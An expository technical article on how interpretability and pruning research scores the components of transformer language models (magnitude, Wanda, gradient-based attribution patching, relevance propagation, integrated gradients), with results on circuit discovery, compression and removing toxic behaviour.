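# Gradient, relevance and weight-size scores for locating the parts of a language model behind a behaviour

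## What it means to locate a behaviour in a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Locating a behaviour means finding the parts of the network that produce it. The behaviour may be unwelcome, such as insulting the user or repeating one phrase endlessly, or a small skill, such as picking the right name to finish a sentence. Researchers usually give each part of the network a score meant to measure its contribution to the behaviour, remove the parts that the scores single out, and see what the model then does. They compute these scores in several ways, which do not always single out the same parts.

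### The parts of a transformer

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a network that consists of a stack of similar layers. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer then adds two things to that vector, one from an attention block and one from a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The running total is the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the stream after layer *i* as

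r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i),

where a(i) is the output of the attention block and m(i) the output of the MLP. No layer overwrites what came before. It can only add, though a later part can cancel an earlier one by adding its negative.

An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel. Heads are the only parts of the model that carry information from one token's position to another's. Each head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens the head draws on, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from them into the stream. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this research began, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

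The MLP treats each position separately. A matrix called the up projection turns the stream's vector into a longer one, and a nonlinear function then acts on each entry separately. The resulting entries are the activations of the MLP's neurons. A second matrix, the down projection, mixes them back into a vector of the stream's width. Each entry of that vector blends thousands of neurons, so it matters whether one scores components before or after the down projection. Arora and colleagues compared the two in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, on the task of choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. They needed about a hundredth as many components before the down projection as after it. They hypothesise that training tends to line up separate features with separate neurons because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron individually.

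Most of a model's weights are in matrices like these. Each weight links one input to one output, and each row contains all the weights for one output. A row of the up projection therefore defines one neuron, and deleting that row (with the neuron's constant term, if it has one) deletes the neuron. In OPT, an older family of open models from Meta, the two MLP matrices are called fc1 and fc2. Llama models have a third matrix, a gate, which scales each neuron's activation up or down.

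Normalisation layers usually sit before each block and before the final matrix, which turns the residual stream into logits, the raw numbers behind the probabilities. A normalisation layer rescales the whole vector to a standard size, dividing it by a number that depends on every entry. The layer has few weights and people rarely prune it, but it complicates scoring because a change to one component slightly changes how much all the others contribute.

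A component here is any part of a language model that a researcher can score and remove. *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) uses the word this way for anything from a single weight to a whole attention head.

### Scoring words and scoring components

Before attribution methods were applied to a model's components, they mostly explained classifiers by drawing heatmaps over the input (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025, *RelP*). For a language model, such a heatmap shows which words of the prompt the output depended on. It might show that a toxic reply depended on one slur in the question, but it does not show which neurons turned the slur into a toxic reply, so it gives no hint about what to change in the model.

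Scoring a model's components uses largely the same mathematics as scoring its input words. A method that works back from the output to the input words passes through every layer in between, so it can also score the components at any layer. A word's score applies only to the text it appears in, but the model has the same neurons and weights for every text, so Hatefi and colleagues average each component's score over a reference set, a collection of texts they choose to represent either ordinary language or the behaviour in question.

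### Ablation and activation patching

A score only estimates a component's role, so finding out what the component does requires intervening on it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced a task that has since become standard for such experiments, indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads "Then, Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to" and should continue with "Anna". Success can be measured as the logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Tom". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small averaged a difference of 3.56 and preferred the right name 99.3 per cent of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives two practical reasons for choosing IOI: the answer is a single token, and templates let the researcher vary names, places and objects in a controlled way.

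The bluntest intervention is ablation, which removes a component and measures what changes. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the component's average output as a kind of constant. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference texts. If a head always outputs some name, its average output still indicates a name, but not which one. The average can, however, be a state the model never enters by itself. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, cites two neurons whose joint activations lie on a circle, so that their mean is at the centre. This risk is greater with zero ablation, so *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models, advises caution in interpreting zero-ablation results.

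Activation patching is more targeted. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and stores its activations. The experimenter then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replaces a single component's activation with the stored one, and measures how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Whatever the two prompts share, such as their language and the fact that they are about a place, stays the same. If the prompts were instead an English sentence and its Italian translation, the same procedure would locate the parts that register the language. A patching result is always about the difference between two particular prompts, which is easy to forget when quoting the result.

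### Necessary, sufficient, specific

Patching can copy activations in either direction between a clean prompt, which shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which is an altered version of it. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether a component is necessary, meaning that the behaviour breaks without it. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient, meaning that it restores the behaviour by itself. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two tests can give different answers. In their example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an attention head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron in the next layer that responds to the two words together. Both components are necessary, but only the neuron is sufficient, because restoring its activation brings back the behaviour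 regardless of what the earlier components did.

The same words apply to sets of components. A circuit is a subset of components that is enough to produce a behaviour when the researcher removes the rest. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some detect that "Tom" has occurred twice, others steer later heads away from the repeated name, and others, called name movers, copy the remaining name to the output. The researchers wanted the circuit alone to do the task as well as the whole model, and to contain everything the model uses for the task. It did well on the first criterion but fell short on the hardest tests of the second.

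Editing a located set may also have an effect only because it damages the model, in which case editing any other set of that size would have done as well. A located set should therefore be specific, meaning that comparable components chosen at random do not have the same effect. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) used various scores to pick out rows of weight matrices by contrasting harmful with benign prompts. Zeroing those rows made the models begin to refuse requests involving hate and crime, but zeroing random rows in the same layers did not. The rows were specific by this test, and they were sufficient in the sense that editing them was enough to install the refusal. They were not unique, because different scoring methods picked largely non-overlapping sets of rows and each set worked.

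That outcome is unsurprising if a behaviour can have more than one location. Mueller borrows an example from the philosophy of causation in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment. Each throw is sufficient to break the bottle but neither is necessary, because the other would still break it. An investigator who removed one throw at a time would therefore have to conclude that neither caused the break.

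Something close to this happens in real models. GPT-2 small still did well at IOI when Wang and colleagues knocked out the MLP of any one layer after the first, but it could no longer do the task when they knocked out all of those MLPs together. They also found backup heads, which take over copying the name only when the regular name movers are gone. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports a group of components in transformers trained to sort. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by about 3 per cent on average and removing the whole group lowered it by about 25 per cent, although the second figure varied enormously between training runs. Mueller thinks truly redundant causes may be rarer in language models than the bottle example suggests, because most joint effects are sums of separate effects, so removing one part alone still has a detectable effect. Backup heads support this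 to a degree. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect, leaving 30 per cent visible.

### Why cheap scores stand in for interventions

Even a good intervention is too slow to apply to every component of a large model, because each intervention needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for one prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. At one run per second, testing them all would take some 85 years, and a reliable answer needs many prompts. Components can also be redundant, so that intervening on one alone has little effect, and investigators then have to test pairs. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small already form 10,296 pairs, and larger combinations quickly become too numerous to test.

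To save compute, researchers score all components at once and intervene only on the most promising ones. For a pair of prompts, the gradient method that Kramár and colleagues study needs two forward runs and one backward run to estimate every component's effect. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) point out in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that such estimates can be far from the measured effects, and that checking every one would undo the saving in compute.

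Three kinds of score can be used to locate the components behind a behaviour. A gradient score estimates how sensitive the output is to a change in the component. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output's value among the components, working backwards through the layers by fixed rules. Weight-size scores do not use the output. Magnitude is the absolute value of a weight, while Wanda, a pruning method from 2023, multiplies that value by the size of the activations entering the weight.

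These differences limit what each score can locate. A weight's magnitude is the same whether the question is about toxicity or about Anna and Tom. Its Wanda score can change, but only because the researcher feeds in different texts. Gradient and LRP scores are tied more directly to a behaviour because the researcher must choose an output to explain, such as the difference between two logits. Whether this makes them more accurate has to be tested.

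### Three things called sparsity

Papers on this subject often report that something is "sparse", and the word covers at least three quantities.

The pruning rate is the share of components removed, and the researcher chooses it. When Hatefi and colleagues remove half the weights in every row of a matrix, the matrix is 50 per cent sparse because they chose that rate.

Score concentration is the degree to which a method gives high scores to only a few components. To measure it, Hatefi and colleagues took the LRP and Wanda scores for all 154 linear layers of TinyLlama, a small open model, rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, and counted how many exceeded a given threshold. Fewer LRP scores than Wanda scores exceeded it. Concentration is a property of the scoring method, and it is easily changed. Squaring every rescaled score would push most of them towards zero and make the method look more concentrated,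 but it wouldn't change the ranking or which components are removed.

The size of a circuit is the number of components that must stay for the behaviour to survive. It comes closest to a fact about the model, but it depends on how much loss of performance one tolerates and on what one counts. Arora and colleagues got near-perfect results on verb agreement with about 200 neurons. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues makes up 1.1 per cent of GPT-2 small if one counts each head separately at each token position, and 18 per cent if one counts each head once. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports separate pruning rates for attention heads, MLP blocks and neurons. This is more informative than a single overall percentage, which would have hidden that, for IOI in Llama models, the attention parts were far easier to prune than the MLP blocks.

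### Removing a behaviour without retraining

Much of the practical interest in locating behaviours comes from models that produce toxic text. The usual remedies are to clean the training data or to train the model further on better examples. Hatefi and colleagues object that both are expensive and that further training can alter abilities worth keeping. If a small set of components is responsible for the toxic behaviour, one could set them to zero once and leave the rest of the model unchanged. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) gives some reason to think that such sets exist. It describes a compact set of weights whose removal makes harmful responses less frequent while largely preserving general abilities. The method scores weights on harmful examples and leaves in place those that matter for benign tasks.

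Removing toxic text from a model's output requires finding components that are jointly necessary for producing it but not needed for ordinary text. A circuit in the strict sense may not meet this requirement. It is sufficient to produce the behaviour, but deleting it will not stop the behaviour if the model has a backup elsewhere.

The usual check on ordinary text is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the text. It is *e* raised to the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A perplexity of 6 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had to pick among six equally likely tokens, so lower is better. On WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Hatefi and colleagues measured a perplexity of 5.48 for the intact Llama-2-7B and 16.13 after they removed half its weights by magnitude. So large an increase clearly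 indicates damage. A steady perplexity is weaker evidence that the model is undamaged, because an average over encyclopedia articles could miss the loss of a skill those articles rarely require.

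## Scoring by weight size and activation size

Magnitude, |w|, is the simplest score, since computing it doesn't require texts or running the model. Researchers devised weight-size scores to make networks smaller, not to explain them. In 1989 a method called Optimal Brain Damage used second derivatives to estimate how much removing a given weight would raise a network's training loss. Magnitude pruning, usually credited to a 2015 paper by Song Han and colleagues, removes the smallest weights and needs no derivatives. It worked well on smaller networks, usually with retraining afterwards, but it damages large language models even when it removes a fairly small share of their weights.

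*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains the failure with a neuron that has two inputs, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose w₁ is 0.1 and w₂ is 1, but x₁ is typically 100 and x₂ typically 1. Magnitude pruning removes w₁ because it is the smaller weight, even though w₁x₁ contributes 10 to the output and w₂x₂ only 1. Inputs this uneven are common in language models. In models with more than roughly six billion weights, a few entries of the vectors passing between layers are about 100 times larger than the rest, and setting those entries to zero badly harms the model's predictions.

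### Wanda

The remedy that Sun and colleagues propose is Wanda, short for "weights and activations". For the weight that links input *j* to output *i* of a matrix, the score is

S(i,j) = |w(i,j)| · ‖X(j)‖₂,

where ‖X(j)‖₂ is the L2 norm of input *j* over the reference set: square the input's activation at every token of every text, add up the squares and take the root. The researchers also tried other norms, and this one tended to work best.

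The Wanda score measures exactly how far the matrix's output moves when one weight alone is removed. Setting w(i,j) to zero changes output *i* at each token by w(i,j) times the activation of input *j* there. Squaring these changes and summing them over all tokens gives the square of the score. The score is not exact for several weights removed together. If two inputs are always equal and their weights to the same output are 1 and −1, both weights can score high, yet removing the pair changes nothing. *QK-Wanda* (2026) points out that deleting one weight leaves the Wanda scores of the others unchanged as long as the inputs stay fixed.

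SparseGPT, an earlier pruning method, does account for such interactions and adjusts the surviving weights to compensate for the lost ones. The benefit is small when half the weights are pruned. On LLaMA-7B, Sun and colleagues measured a perplexity of 7.22 with SparseGPT and 7.26 with Wanda, against 5.68 for the intact model. Computing the scores took 203 seconds for SparseGPT and about half a second for Wanda, not counting the forward pass that both methods need.

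Unlike ordinary magnitude pruning, Wanda ranks each weight only against the others in its row, so every output loses the same share of its weights. Sun and colleagues varied this choice separately from the score. With magnitude as the score, perplexity on LLaMA-7B was 17.29 when weights were ranked across a whole matrix, 13.41 within rows, and 8.86 within columns. All the weights in a column share one input, so ranking within columns avoids comparing weights whose inputs differ in scale. Much of magnitude's poor reputation thus comes from such comparisons. Wanda gives the same result as magnitude within columns, because its second factor is the same for the whole column.

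### What both scores leave out

Sun and colleagues describe Wanda as a revival of Optimal Brain Damage that aims to preserve each neuron's own output rather than the performance of the whole network. Wanda therefore takes little compute, but its score doesn't account for what happens after the matrix, where later layers may amplify a neuron's activity, cancel it or leave it unused.

Hatefi and colleagues give the example of a neuron that has large weights but stays inactive. Magnitude overrates all of its weights, while Wanda corrects the scores of only the outgoing ones. If the neuron's activation is zero on every text, its outgoing weights, in the down projection, get a Wanda score of zero, as they should. Its incoming weights can still score high, because their inputs come from the residual stream and are as large for this neuron as for any other in the layer. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients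 Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (2026) makes the same general criticism that size-based scores can rate parameters highly even when they have no function.

Activation size alone is also a poor guide to which neurons a task needs. In *Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning*, Yang, Jang and colleagues (2022) pruned neurons from T5, a Google model that handles many tasks, and tested it on six. Keeping the neurons with the largest activations worked about as well as keeping random ones. Scoring each neuron by its activation multiplied by the gradient of the correct answer's probability worked better in most cases.

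### Telling one behaviour from another

Hatefi and colleagues look for the components behind an unwanted behaviour, such as toxicity, by subtracting each component's score on texts that show the behaviour from its score on general texts. Scoring by weight magnitude cannot separate toxicity from anything else the model does, because a weight's magnitude does not depend on the text and the difference is therefore always zero.

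With Wanda, the contrastive score is

|w(i,j)| · (‖X(j)‖ on general texts − ‖X(j)‖ on toxic texts).

The score is most negative for large weights whose inputs are more active on toxic texts. An L2 norm grows with the number of tokens, so the two reference sets must have the same number of tokens, or the score must use an average over tokens instead. Eswar and colleagues use the root mean square.

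The bracket in this formula depends only on the input. A neuron that responds to slurs will be more active on toxic texts whether it leads the model to produce more slurs or to avoid them, so all the weights that carry its activation onward get a negative contrast. The contrast is even less informative about neurons in the first MLP matrix, because they have the same inputs. A neuron's row gets a strongly negative total if it has large weights on the inputs that toxic texts excite, even if positive and negative terms cancel and the neuron never becomes active.

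Choosing which texts to compute activations on can still be useful. *Frustratingly Easy Task-aware Pruning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses both general and task-specific texts so that compression keeps the weights that matter to the task. Protecting a skill this way is easier than locating it, because keeping some irrelevant weights does little harm.

### Why attention heads are a problem

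Hatefi and colleagues state that Wanda cannot score an attention head. Wanda scores individual weights, whereas a head consists of slices of four weight matrices. Much of what a head does also happens in a step without weights, which converts the products of queries and keys into the share of attention each earlier token receives. A method that scores activations can instead score the head's output directly.

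*Cascaded Multi-Granularity Pruning for On-Device LLM Inference in Industrial IoT* (2026) adds up the Wanda scores of each head's weights and then ranks the heads within each layer. So Wanda can score heads, but the total is hard to interpret. The query, key and value matrices of all heads in a layer have the same inputs, so those parts of the total reflect little more than the sizes of the weights. Only the output matrix receives activations that the head itself produces. The total also mixes errors in where a head attends with errors in what it copies. *QK-Wanda* addresses part of this problem by scoring query and key weights jointly, but it still removes individual weights. Totals for whole rows are no safer, and Eswar and colleagues found that models collapsed when they ranked rows across layers by Wanda score.

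### The compression test

Hatefi and colleagues compared magnitude, Wanda and LRP as tools for compression. They took three Llama-type models and removed half the weights in every row of every linear layer, without retraining. For Wanda and LRP, they computed scores on 128 samples of 2,048 tokens from C4, a large collection of web text, and repeated this with three random seeds. They then measured perplexity on WikiText2 and mean accuracy, in per cent, on seven sets of questions for which the models had no special training.

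| Model | Measure | Intact | Magnitude | Wanda | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | Perplexity | 7.98 | 24.42 | 11.52 | 11.85 |
| TinyLlama | Accuracy | 48.74 | 41.38 | 45.46 | 44.71 |
| Llama-2-7B | Perplexity | 5.48 | 16.13 | 6.94 | 7.14 |
| Llama-2-7B | Accuracy | 59.67 | 51.26 | 55.92 | 54.72 |
| Llama-3-8B | Perplexity | 6.13 | 206.82 | 9.86 | 9.82 |
| Llama-3-8B | Accuracy | 63.91 | 38.77 | 57.07 | 55.18 |

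Magnitude is clearly the worst of the three, and pruning Llama-3-8B by it makes the model nearly useless. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 81.22 to 42.66 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The damage varies between models. In tests by Sun and colleagues, pruning by magnitude more than tripled the perplexity of LLaMA-7B but raised that of LLaMA-65B only from 3.56 to 5.90.

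Wanda and LRP perform similarly. On Llama-3-8B, their difference in perplexity is within the margin of error, but Wanda's lead of almost two points in accuracy is well outside it. The ranking of the scores is less consistent on single tasks. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, Llama-2-7B did better after pruning by magnitude than by either of the other scores. LRP improves with more reference texts, and with a much larger set it overtook Wanda on TinyLlama.

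The table shows that Wanda is good at finding weights that a model can do without, and that tracing the model's output backwards, as LRP does, brings little or no advantage for this purpose. It does not show how well either method locates a behaviour, because the reference texts were ordinary web pages and gave the scores no particular behaviour to find. The scores had to identify the less useful half of the weights, whereas removing toxicity requires identifying a few components at the other end of the ranking, and a score can be reliable at one end and poor at the other. Every row of a weight matrix also lost exactly half its weights, so the methods never had to compare the importance of different neurons or layers.

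### Adding gradients and measured effects

Several researchers have tried to supply what size-based scores leave out. Yang, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *Wanda++*, add a gradient term to the score:

S(i,j) = (α · G(i,j) + ‖X(j)‖₂) · |w(i,j)|.

Here G(i,j) measures how sensitive the size of one layer's output is to the weight, and α is a constant, set to 100. The formula comes from GBLM, a 2023 method in which G is instead the gradient of the whole model's prediction error. On LLaMA-3.1-8B with half the weights removed, perplexity was 9.99 with Wanda, 9.92 with the single-layer gradient and 9.90 with GBLM. It fell to 9.22 only when Yang and colleagues also adjusted the surviving weights, so nearly all the gain on this model came from that adjustment. The gradient term helped more on OpenLLaMA-3B, where it lowered perplexity from 12.37 to 10.78, but GBLM again did about as well as the single-layer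 version. GBLM was also much slower. Pruning a model with seven billion weights took 55 seconds with Wanda, 147 seconds with the single-layer gradient and 5,801 seconds with GBLM.

*F-WANDA* (2026) reweights Wanda with Fisher information, a measure built from squared gradients, and lets the number of weights removed differ between rows. On Llama-2-7B with half the weights removed, perplexity was 6.85, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was 1.6 points higher than with Wanda, but pruning took about 2.4 times as long. The perplexity and accuracy figures come from a single seed, though the gain on the 13-billion-weight model was similar. When two of every four neighbouring weights must be removed, every row loses the same share, so the method becomes identical to Wanda.

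*OBC-Prune* (2026) uses causal effects to change the reference data but keeps the same score. It estimates how much each sentence in a model's written reasoning affects the final answer, and counts the tokens of influential sentences more heavily when SparseGPT prunes the model. In tests on a small reasoning model with 40 per cent of its weights removed, treating all sentences alike lowered accuracy on mathematics problems to 75.0 per cent, one of the largest drops from leaving out any part of the method.

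Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, intervene on the model before scoring it. They mask each attention head in turn, measure how much the model's error on reasoning problems rises, convert the rise to a factor between 1 and 10, and multiply the magnitudes of the head's weights by that factor. After they removed 20 per cent of the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model scored 70.8 per cent on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, against 43.9 per cent with Wanda. Their method's perplexity was slightly worse than Wanda's, 9.57 against 8.70, so perplexity did not reveal the skill that the model lost when pruned with Wanda.

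In the same experiment, however, the new method did worse than Wanda on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, scoring 65.4 per cent against 72.1 at this pruning rate. Wanda had scored only 59.5 per cent with half as many weights removed. Removing more weights should not make a model better at arithmetic, so some of these differences are probably noise, or depend on whether the pruned model still writes its answer in the required format. With 50 per cent of weights removed, Llama-3's perplexity rose to 428.2 with the new method, against 55.6 with Wanda. Sheth and colleagues attribute this to the MLP weights. They had no separate measurements for those weights, so they used the average factor of the attention heads in the same layer.

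## Scoring by gradients

Wanda accounts for a weight's input but not for how the result affects the rest of the network. For gradient scores, the researcher starts from the model's output and chooses a number M that measures the behaviour, such as the logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Tom". The gradient of M gives, for each component, the rate at which M changes when the component's value changes slightly. Training uses the same computation, with the training loss as M. A single backward pass, which works through the layers from last to first, computes the gradient for every component.

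### From a slope to a score

A gradient describes tiny changes, while ablation and patching make large ones. The usual bridge is a first-order Taylor estimate, which assumes that the slope stays the same over the whole change. If an intervention changes a component's activation from a to a + δ, then

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ δ · ∂M/∂a.

If the activation is a vector, such as a head's output, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Kramár and colleagues credit the idea to papers from 2016 and 2017, which used it to reduce the computation needed to run image-recognition networks.

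The score depends on the intervention it estimates. Setting the activation to zero means δ = −a, so removal lowers M by about a · ∂M/∂a, or gradient times activation. This kind of score usually beat activation size alone when Yang, Jang and colleagues pruned T5. For mean ablation, δ is the average activation minus a. Setting a weight to zero gives w · ∂M/∂w, or gradient times weight. Replacing the activation with its value a′ on another prompt gives (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a, an estimate called attribution patching.

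Gradient times weight has a simple relation to Wanda. For the weight from input *j* to output *i* of a matrix, it works out as

w(i,j) · Σ X(j) · g(i),

where the sum runs over tokens, X(j) is the input's activation at a token, and g(i) is the slope of M with respect to output *i* at that token. Wanda uses the same weight and the same inputs but leaves out g(i). For a neuron that stays inactive, g(i) is zero or close to it because the nonlinearity is flat there. The neuron's incoming weights therefore score near zero, whereas Wanda can rate them highly. Gradient scores also have signs. If one adds them up along a neuron's row, opposing contributions cancel, and the total (apart from the constant term) is the neuron's gradient times activation, taken before the nonlinearity.

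The sign of a score shows whether a component raises or lowers M on a given text, which matters to anyone who wants to remove only the parts that promote a behaviour. However, averaging signed scores can hide a component, because a head that raises M on half the texts and lowers it on the other half has an average score near zero. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by taking absolute values before averaging, but the result no longer shows the direction of the effect.

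### Attribution patching

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes a method that began as a project at Anthropic. The experimenter runs the model on a clean and a corrupted prompt, stores both sets of activations, and makes one backward pass from the corrupted run. Each component's score is the difference between its two activations, multiplied by its gradient. The method also works in the other direction, with the gradient from the clean run.

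A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the whole procedure takes about as much as four forward passes, however many components there are. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, and patching each of them separately at every position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 runs, about 30,000 times as much computation as attribution patching. Nanda concedes that the comparison is a little unfair, because a sensible experimenter would patch whole layers first and subdivide only those that matter.

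The scores also add up within a layer. An attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score is the sum over token positions. Scores from different layers don't add up this way, because part of the change in a layer 8 head may come from a head in layer 7. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy apply the estimate to edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. Pruning the edges with the smallest estimated effects recovered circuits better than earlier automated methods, which relied on real patching.

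Nanda recommends the method mainly for choosing which components to test with actual patching. Scoring a component too high then wastes one run, but scoring it too low is worse because nobody will ever test it.

The choice of M affects the accuracy. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, most patching effects are linear and additive in the logits, while log probability can saturate. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared choices of M on 128 neurons of Pythia-410M, a small open model. The typical error was 33.3 per cent for a logit, 38.9 per cent for a difference of two logits and 40.9 per cent for a log probability. Kramár and colleagues nonetheless use log probability, because a logit difference depends on which wrong answer one picks, and many prompts have several plausible continuations.

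Where one reads the neuron matters even more. In the same model, Zhang and Wang found a median error of 35.2 per cent for neurons read before their nonlinearity and 4.3 per cent for neurons read after it. Both readings describe the same neurons, so the activation after the nonlinearity is the better choice for scoring neurons by gradient.

### Where the slope misleads

The attention step is the clearest example of how a gradient can give a wrong estimate. The softmax function turns a head's raw attention scores into weights that sum to one. Suppose a head attends to two tokens and the first leads by 6 points. The first token then has a weight of 0.998, and the curve is nearly flat there, with a slope of 0.0025. If a patch lowers the lead by 8 points, to −2, the weight falls to 0.119, a change of −0.88. The gradient estimate is −8 times the slope, or only −0.02. If the patch instead raises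 the lead from −2 to 6, the starting slope is 0.105 and the estimate is 0.84, close to the true change of 0.88. So the same pair of prompts can give a good or a useless estimate, depending on which run supplies the gradient. When Kramár and colleagues compared estimates with real patches in Pythia-12B, many of the components whose effects the gradient badly underestimated were queries and keys, which affect the output through this function.

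Normalisation layers make gradient estimates less accurate when the patch is large. These layers rescale the residual stream, so making it slightly longer has no effect, and the gradient in that direction is correctly zero. If a patch replaces the whole stream with a perpendicular vector of the same length, the model loses the old vector's contribution and gains the new one's, but the gradient estimate includes only the gain. This error hardly matters for small patches, because a single head's output is a small part of the stream and mostly perpendicular to the rest.

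This fits what Nanda found on IOI in GPT-2 small, where the estimates were good for the outputs of heads and most layers but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP. In larger models the problem can extend to MLPs in general. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report a correlation of 0.006 between the gradient estimates and the real effects for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large. The correlation was 0.956 for relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP.

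A component's direct and indirect effects can also nearly cancel, so that a small error in estimating one causes a large relative error in the total. For example, a component may raise M directly by 10 and lower it by 9 through later layers, for a total of 1. If the estimate overstates the indirect effect by a tenth, the total comes out at 0.1. Kramár and colleagues found that such cases tend to be specific to one pair of prompts, so averaging over many pairs makes them less harmful.

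The gradient can also be accurate and still give the wrong impression. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, show that the gradient for the raw attention score of token *j* is

s(j) · Σ s(k) · (g(j) − g(k)),

where the sum runs over the other tokens *k*, s is a token's attention weight and g is the slope of M with respect to that weight. If two tokens each have half the attention and carry the same information, their g values are equal and the gradient is zero. Lowering one score only shifts attention to the other token, which supplies the same information. A real patch of that one score would have no effect either, but lowering both scores together would. This is the bottle and the two rocks again, inside a single attention head. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined,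 on average 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

### Integrated gradients

One remedy for a changing slope is to measure it at several points. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, moves the activation in small steps from a to a + δ, computes the gradient at each step, and multiplies the average gradient by δ. The result would be exact with infinitely many steps, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change, but a few steps are often enough. In the softmax example, four evenly spaced points give an estimate of −0.89, close to the true −0.88.

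This method needs a separate path for every component. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so ten steps per head require 10,240 backward passes for one prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this takes about 25 days per task on one graphics processor. A faster version moves all components along their paths together and needs only ten passes per prompt, but each component's score then includes its interactions with all the others, so it no longer estimates the effect of patching that component alone.

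Averaging gradients along a path does not remove all the error. Each is still an ordinary gradient, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues note that gradients in large networks are often noisy. On IOI in Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang measured an error of 17.26 per cent with 10 steps and 18.47 per cent with 35. If a changing slope were the only cause, more steps should have brought the error towards zero, so part of it probably has another source, perhaps in the numerical computation.

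### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang instead estimate how fast the slope itself changes. They split the error of attribution patching into two parts:

error = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ).

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of M with respect to the component's activation, and δᵀHδ measures how strongly M curves in the direction of the patch. Φ(δ) is the remainder. For small patches, Φ(δ) shrinks with the cube of the patch's size and the Hessian term with the square.

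The full Hessian of a large activation would take a lot of computation, but the correction needs only the Hessian's product with δ. To get this product, one computes the gradient, multiplies it by δ and differentiates the result. In Pythia-410M this took 2.8 times as long as attribution patching alone.

The same quantity gives a warning sign. The reliability score is the size of the Hessian term divided by the size of the original estimate:

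R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 · |estimate|).

When R is far below 1, the curvature hardly changes the estimate. When R is near 1, the correction for curvature is about as large as the estimate, and the estimate may have the wrong sign. R tends to flag too many estimates as unreliable. With a threshold of 0.3 on Pythia-410M, it caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40 per cent of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large.

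In the softmax example R is about 4, so the estimate is clearly suspect, but one correction improves it only from −0.02 to −0.10, because the curvature at the starting point isn't enough to predict how steep the curve becomes further on. Zhang and Wang therefore also split the patch into several steps and correct each one. Five corrected steps give −0.92 here. In general the remaining error falls with the square of the number of steps.

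Their main theoretical claim is that most of the error comes from how the network responds downstream of the component. For neurons read before their nonlinearity, they compared the curvature of M through the whole network with the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. The whole-network curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature alone produced errors above 750 per cent, worse than no correction.

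That comparison somewhat overstates the case. By the chain rule, the neuron's own curvature affects M only after being multiplied by the slope of M with respect to the neuron's activation, and the local formula they test omits this factor. Their measurements also show that the neuron's nonlinearity matters a great deal, since most of the error disappeared when they read the neuron after the nonlinearity. The comparison does establish that one cannot judge an estimate's reliability from the component's activation function alone.

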